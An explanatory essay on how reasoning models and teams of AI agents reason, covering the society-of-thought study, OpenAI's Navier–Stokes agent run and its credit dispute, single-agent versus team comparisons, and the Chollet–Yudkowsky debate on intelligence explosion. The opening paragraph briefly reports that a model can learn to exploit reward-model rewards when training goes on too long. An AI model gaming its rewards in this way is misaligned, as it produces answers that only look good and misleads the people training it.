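Training on checkable problems raised the AIME score by 15 points and the score on open-ended requests by less than 6. The last stage raised the open-ended score by more than 25 points. It included rewards from a second model, which DeepSeek had trained on 66,000 pairs of answers to predict which of two answers is better. An earlier DeepSeek model had chosen the better answer in each pair, so the standard for good writing still came from text. A reward model like this may also favor answers that merely look good. *DeepSeek-R1*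 describes how a model can learn to exploit these rewards if training goes on too long, which is why the researchers used them only in the final 400 steps.

Mathematics is only partly checkable, since Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but not that anyone can follow it. Moshkovitz told Aaronson that the Unique Games paper was so badly written that it was impossible to read without help from AI, and that many of its citations were irrelevant. OpenAI has promised better citations and clearer exposition in future releases. The model had presumably read thousands of well-written papers, so a lack of good examples can't explain the bad writing. R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese is a similar case. Rewarding a model only for correct answers can apparently make it worse at something it learned from its corpus, at least when that part of its work isn't checked.

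## Many AI agents working in conversation

Language models trained on checkable problems often write out their reasoning as something like an argument. A model may follow a line of algebra with "Wait, that can't be right" and then try a different approach. Some theorists think people evolved to reason by arguing with one another, and that a person thinking alone holds a similar conversation in her head. If language models work similarly, some of their ability may come from this back-and-forth and not just from longer practice. Developers have also begun to run many copies of a model at once and let them message each other, which allows a more direct test of this idea.

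### Several voices in one model

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that reasoning models improve by simulating a discussion. Two of the colleagues, James Evans and Agüera y Arcas, also co-wrote the essay about the Sumerian scribe. The team gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and following instructions to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary chat models built on the same base models. Each reasoning model therefore differed from its chat counterpart mainly in its later training.

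Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then read the written working and counted four behaviours: asking a question and answering it, switching point of view, bringing two views into conflict, and reconciling them. R1's working was more likely than its counterpart's to contain questions with answers (by about 35 percentage points), switches of view (21 points) and reconciliation (19 points). For QwQ-32B the differences were 46, 38 and 34 points, and conflicts between views were 29 points more likely.

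Reasoning models write long answers, and a longer text is more likely to contain a question somewhere, so the researchers compared answers to the same problem and adjusted for length. The differences remained. Ordinary models rarely wrote this way, whether they had 8 billion parameters or 671 billion. R1 did it more on harder problems.

On one chemistry problem, the ordinary model reasoned straight through to a wrong answer, "8 is a reasonable estimate". R1 kept correcting itself, and Gemini identified five voices in R1's reasoning, including a sceptic that rechecked assumptions and one that recalled similar reactions. Kim, Lai and colleagues call this a "society of thought".

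### Adding surprise

These counts show only that the better models write more conversationally. To test whether the conversation makes them better, the researchers altered a smaller model with 8 billion parameters, which had learned from R1's output. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into thousands of features, many of them recognisable. They picked a feature that is active on words such as "Oh!" that express surprise or realisation, and strengthened it while the model worked on puzzles that involve combining a few numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

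Accuracy on 1,024 puzzles rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. Conversation may explain only part of this large increase. Strengthening a conversational feature chosen at random improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than strengthening a random feature unrelated to conversation. Weakening the surprise feature reduced all four conversational behaviours, yet accuracy fell only to 23.8 per cent.

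Strengthening the feature also made the model compare its results with the target about six more times per puzzle, which is a good way to solve this kind of puzzle. But in the researchers' statistical analysis, checking and similar habits account for only about a fifth of the improvement. The rest could come from the conversation or from some other change they didn't measure.

They also trained a base model with 3 billion parameters on the puzzles by reinforcement learning. Correct answers earned 90 per cent of the reward and correct formatting the other 10 per cent, so nothing rewarded conversation directly. Over 250 steps, accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent, and questions and conflicts became more common. By step 120 the model was using "we" in its reasoning and making remarks such as "Again no luck". Shifts of view became less common after about step 160, when the model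 needed fewer attempts to find an answer.

Before this training, some copies of the model studied solutions written as dialogues, while others studied solutions to the same problems written in a single voice. After 40 steps, the copies that had studied dialogues solved about 38 per cent of the puzzles, and the others solved 28 per cent. In a second small model, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 per cent. This is the best evidence that the form of the reasoning matters, because both groups had seen correct answers to the same problems. But the first model eventually did about as well without this preparation, so studying dialogues may mostly have sped up its learning.

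### One network wrote every voice

Evans and colleagues changed the conversation only in models with 3 or 8 billion parameters, mostly on arithmetic puzzles. For R1 and QwQ-32B, they found only a correlation. This evidence doesn't establish their claim that the conversational structure "causally accounts for the models' accuracy advantage".

It is also unclear whether Gemini was detecting anything social. Its counts agreed fairly well with a human rater's. When the researchers gave it transcripts of real debates without the speakers' names, it attributed 82 per cent of the words correctly for two speakers and 69 per cent for four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so this test doesn't show how many voices Gemini would find in one person's notes. A mathematician working alone who writes "What if *n* is odd? No, that fails too" has asked a question, changed her approach and contradicted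 herself.

In a human group, one member may know something the others don't. R1's sceptic and its other voices come from the same network and work from the same text, so their exchange can't add knowledge the network lacked. It can still help by making the model recheck a step it would otherwise have accepted. The model presumably learned to write such exchanges from the interviews, arguments and forum threads in its training corpus. This fits the origin claim, since the habit came from people's conversations, but it is weaker evidence that the ability belongs to a group.

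Kim, Lai and colleagues leave open whether the model's reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining a discussion. Separate agents provide a better test, because each can work on something the others have not done.

### Ten thousand agents and a vortex

The largest known team of this kind worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether these equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that they do if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In the proof, the fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards and becomes long and thin, spinning faster as it shrinks.

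OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company divided its agents, all running on a new internal model, into groups whose members could message each other, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Staff asked some groups to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Other agents worked on other famous problems, and nearly 100 of them took about 50 hours to solve a similar problem for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

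OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received such ideas and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars.

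The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem, or some 48,000 tokens per message. If 10,000 agents had worked for the whole 88 hours, each would have sent about three messages an hour. They therefore spent most of their effort working separately. Keeping the groups apart at first and then sharing their best ideas fits Muthukrishna and Henrich's warning that too much contact leaves a society with too little variety.

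The run can't show how much the messages contributed, because OpenAI reports no comparison with agents that worked alone on the same budget. The company also switched to a further trained version of the model partway through. Leech and colleagues roughly estimate that the proof used at least 6,500 times as many tokens as each of the October results, which mostly came from single agents, so the extra computing may have mattered more than the conversation. People also made some important decisions, including which problem to concentrate on and when to share ideas between groups.

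### The dispute over credit

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on related problems using models from several companies, including OpenAI. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI says it began its own effort on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that two of the famous problems had been solved. It later realised the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge.

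Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method, according to Scientific American. Bubeck denied it. OpenAI's Euler proof used a very different method and covered the case with no outside force, but its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it was public. It says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this is unlikely.

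The two sides' methods may also be similar because both relied heavily on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. Their technique builds an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution, which together make the fluid break down. The prize problem requires the outside force to be smooth, but it no longer was when they combined the layers. Both AI-assisted efforts seem to have overcome this difficulty. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

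The proof therefore depended on other people's ideas even if OpenAI's account is right in every detail, and a rumour helped to start the work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says the dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. If mathematicians decide that they can't, they may share fewer of their ideas, and future models will have less to learn from.

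### Teams and single agents on the same budget

Controlled comparisons can show what a team adds, although the tasks are much smaller. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave single agents more turns so that single agents and teams had similar total budgets.

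In the first kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In the second, a coordinator assigned work to the other agents and checked it. In the third, all the agents could talk to one another. The fourth combined a coordinator with some direct discussion. The table compares the teams' average success rates with a single agent's.

| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
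|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Ordinary office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Running a computer from the command line | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

These are relative changes. In finance, the success rate rose from 34.9 per cent for one agent to 63.1 per cent for a team with a coordinator. In Minecraft, it fell from 56.8 per cent to 28.2 per cent.

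Financial analysis divides up well because several agents can look into different sources at the same time. Making a stone wall in Minecraft only requires looking up the recipe, moving six blocks to a grid and crafting the wall. One team assigned one agent to research the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to make the wall. Only the third job was necessary, and the discussion used up effort that could have gone into the task.

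The researchers also found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could succeed more than about 45 per cent of the time. There were exceptions, such as the office tasks, where a single agent did well above that level and one kind of team still did slightly better. The tendency would favour a team on Navier–Stokes, where a single agent was presumably very unlikely to succeed, but nothing in the study was close to a problem that takes 88 hours.

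Results on pure reasoning are less encouraging. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, asked questions that require linking several facts, such as where the architect of a certain building was born. They gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same budget of "thinking" tokens, which a model writes before its answer. The single agent did best or was indistinguishable from the best team, except when the budget was too small for any real reasoning.

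They explain this with a result from information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent has in front of it, and *M* the messages that team members write from *C*. If *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another, then

*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*)

because a summary can leave out a clue but can't add one. The result assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything it has. Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when the material is long or full of distractions, because models then miss things that are in front of them. No single agent could have read all 130 billion tokens from the Navier–Stokes run at once. A navigation team has a similar advantage near port.

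### Voting or talking

A team makes several attempts at a problem, which helps even if its members never communicate. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) reviewed nine studies, including the two above, to separate this benefit from that of communication. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten a single attempt by one agent. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts and combine them, for example by taking the most common answer.

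In one of the studies, a single attempt was right 67.0 per cent of the time on average, compared with 71.5 per cent for five agents that debated. A simple vote on the five agents' answers before the debate was right 74.7 per cent of the time, so the debate made the result worse.

Discussion can make a group of agents less accurate if they persuade one another of wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose that in each round 30 per cent of the agents with a wrong answer switch to the right one, and 15 per cent of those with the right answer switch to a wrong one. If half the agents start out right, the gain is 0.5 × 0.30 and the loss 0.5 × 0.15, so the share with the right answer rises from 50 to 57.5 per cent. If 75 per cent start out right, the gain is 0.25 × 0.30 and the loss 0.75 × 0.15, so the share falls to about 71 per cent. At these rates, discussion moves the share towards 0.30 ÷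 (0.30 + 0.15), or 67 per cent, so it lowers the accuracy of groups that start above that level.

When agents know different things, they can solve problems by talking that they can't solve by voting. For example, if three agents each see one coin and must say whether the number of heads is odd, any two of them together can do no better than guess, but all three can answer with certainty if they share what they see. Similarly, the sailors on either side of the *Palau* could each see landmarks that the other couldn't.

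Agents with different information must also share it and use it properly to succeed. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave agents different parts of the evidence for a multiple-choice problem and let them debate. They did worse than random guessing, and worse than agents that received messages with the wrong content. The experiment used one openly available model, and stronger ones may do better.

The Navier–Stokes agents began with the same model, the same internet and much the same problem, so at first they had little private information to share. But agents that spend days on different approaches get different results. If one of them proves a useful intermediate step, a message saves the others from proving it again. This is probably the main benefit of communication between copies of the same model, and short reasoning tests would largely miss it.

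### Agents that need institutions

Evans and colleagues conclude that the next great increase in intelligence will come from societies of agents and people rather than from a single machine that improves itself. An agent with a hard problem can already make copies of itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. Evans and colleagues imagine the copies doing the same, with groups forming and dissolving as the problem requires. They compare the growth of this kind of intelligence to the growth of a city.

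Agents would then need institutions as well as good training. Developers now shape a model's behaviour largely by having people rate its answers, which Evans and colleagues liken to a parent correcting a child. They doubt that this can work for billions of agents, and propose "institutional alignment", in which agents and people take on roles with fixed rules. A court can function whoever the judge and lawyers are, because everyone knows what each role requires. A labour department's AI system might check a company's hiring program for bias, and the courts' system might review another branch of government's risk assessments.

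The controlled comparisons support the view that organisation matters. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimated that coordination failures multiplied wasted work by about 17 in teams without checking, but by about 4 in teams with a coordinator. The effect on final answers was much smaller, with teams failing about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Every kind of team was worse than single agents at planning and at fixing software, while results improved steadily with more capable models, so the comparisons don't suggest that a society of agents is generally the best way to gain ability.

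Checks and balances also depend on people in different roles having different interests and noticing different things. If the auditor and the hiring program run on the same model, they may miss the same kinds of bias. Evans and colleagues suggest giving government systems distinct values, such as fairness and openness, but instructions about values may not help a model detect something its training has led it to miss. Auditors built by different developers would be a better safeguard, though their models have also been trained on much the same text.

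### Chollet and Yudkowsky

Evans and colleagues take up a 2017 argument by the AI researcher François Chollet, who called an "intelligence explosion" impossible. In such an explosion, an AI system slightly better than people at designing AI builds a better one, which builds a better one still. Chollet argued that people's abilities are mostly stored in civilisation, including its books, tools and institutions, and that "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves". Since no one person could build a superhuman AI, he reasoned, no single AI could build something greater than itself. Only a whole civilisation could, at the roughly steady pace at which he thought science had always advanced.

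Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that people depend on their surroundings as much as chimpanzees do, yet have far surpassed chimpanzees. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned only by playing against itself and overtook everything people knew about the game in three days.

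Yudkowsky thought the word "individual" added nothing to Chollet's argument. If a system pursues its goals coherently, it matters little to outsiders whether it is one agent or a hundred. The Navier–Stokes run fits this description, because 10,000 agents pursued one aim and produced one proof. Agents that belong to rival companies and governments would not fit it, so the checks that Evans and colleagues propose might work on them. But a company can control a very large group of agents by itself, and seeing that group as a society doesn't make it safer.

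The reply also discusses how badly human minds combine. In one chess match, Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online with the help of four strong players. Yudkowsky blamed the slowness of speech and expected machines to combine much better. He added that every child has to learn from scratch, whereas a machine's knowledge can be copied. The comparisons of 2025 and 2026 support him on copying more than on communication. Today's agents mostly exchange text, as people do, and often perform worse as a result.

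The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely gives a person great influence, but thought that a simulated population of average people, larger and faster than the real one, would speed up science. AI agents that can be copied are close to what he described. A company that has trained one capable model can run 10,000 copies within days, and each starts with everything the original learned from its corpus. Chollet was largely right about where the knowledge comes from, but if much of it is in writing, a machine can learn it and then be copied. His argument therefore does less to rule out rapid progress than he supposed.

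Henrich's model of skill allows a rough estimate of how much the extra copies help. A copied file has none of the average shortfall α that makes small groups lose skills, so the best of *N* attempts exceeds the original by about β ln *N*, where β is the spread of the attempts. If agents follow the same pattern, 100 copies gain about 4.6β and 10,000 copies about 9.2β, so a hundred times as many agents only doubles the gain. Sharing out the work can do better when a problem divides into parts. Otherwise, increasing β may help more than adding agents, and OpenAI's staff presumably hoped to do this when they told the groups to try different approaches.
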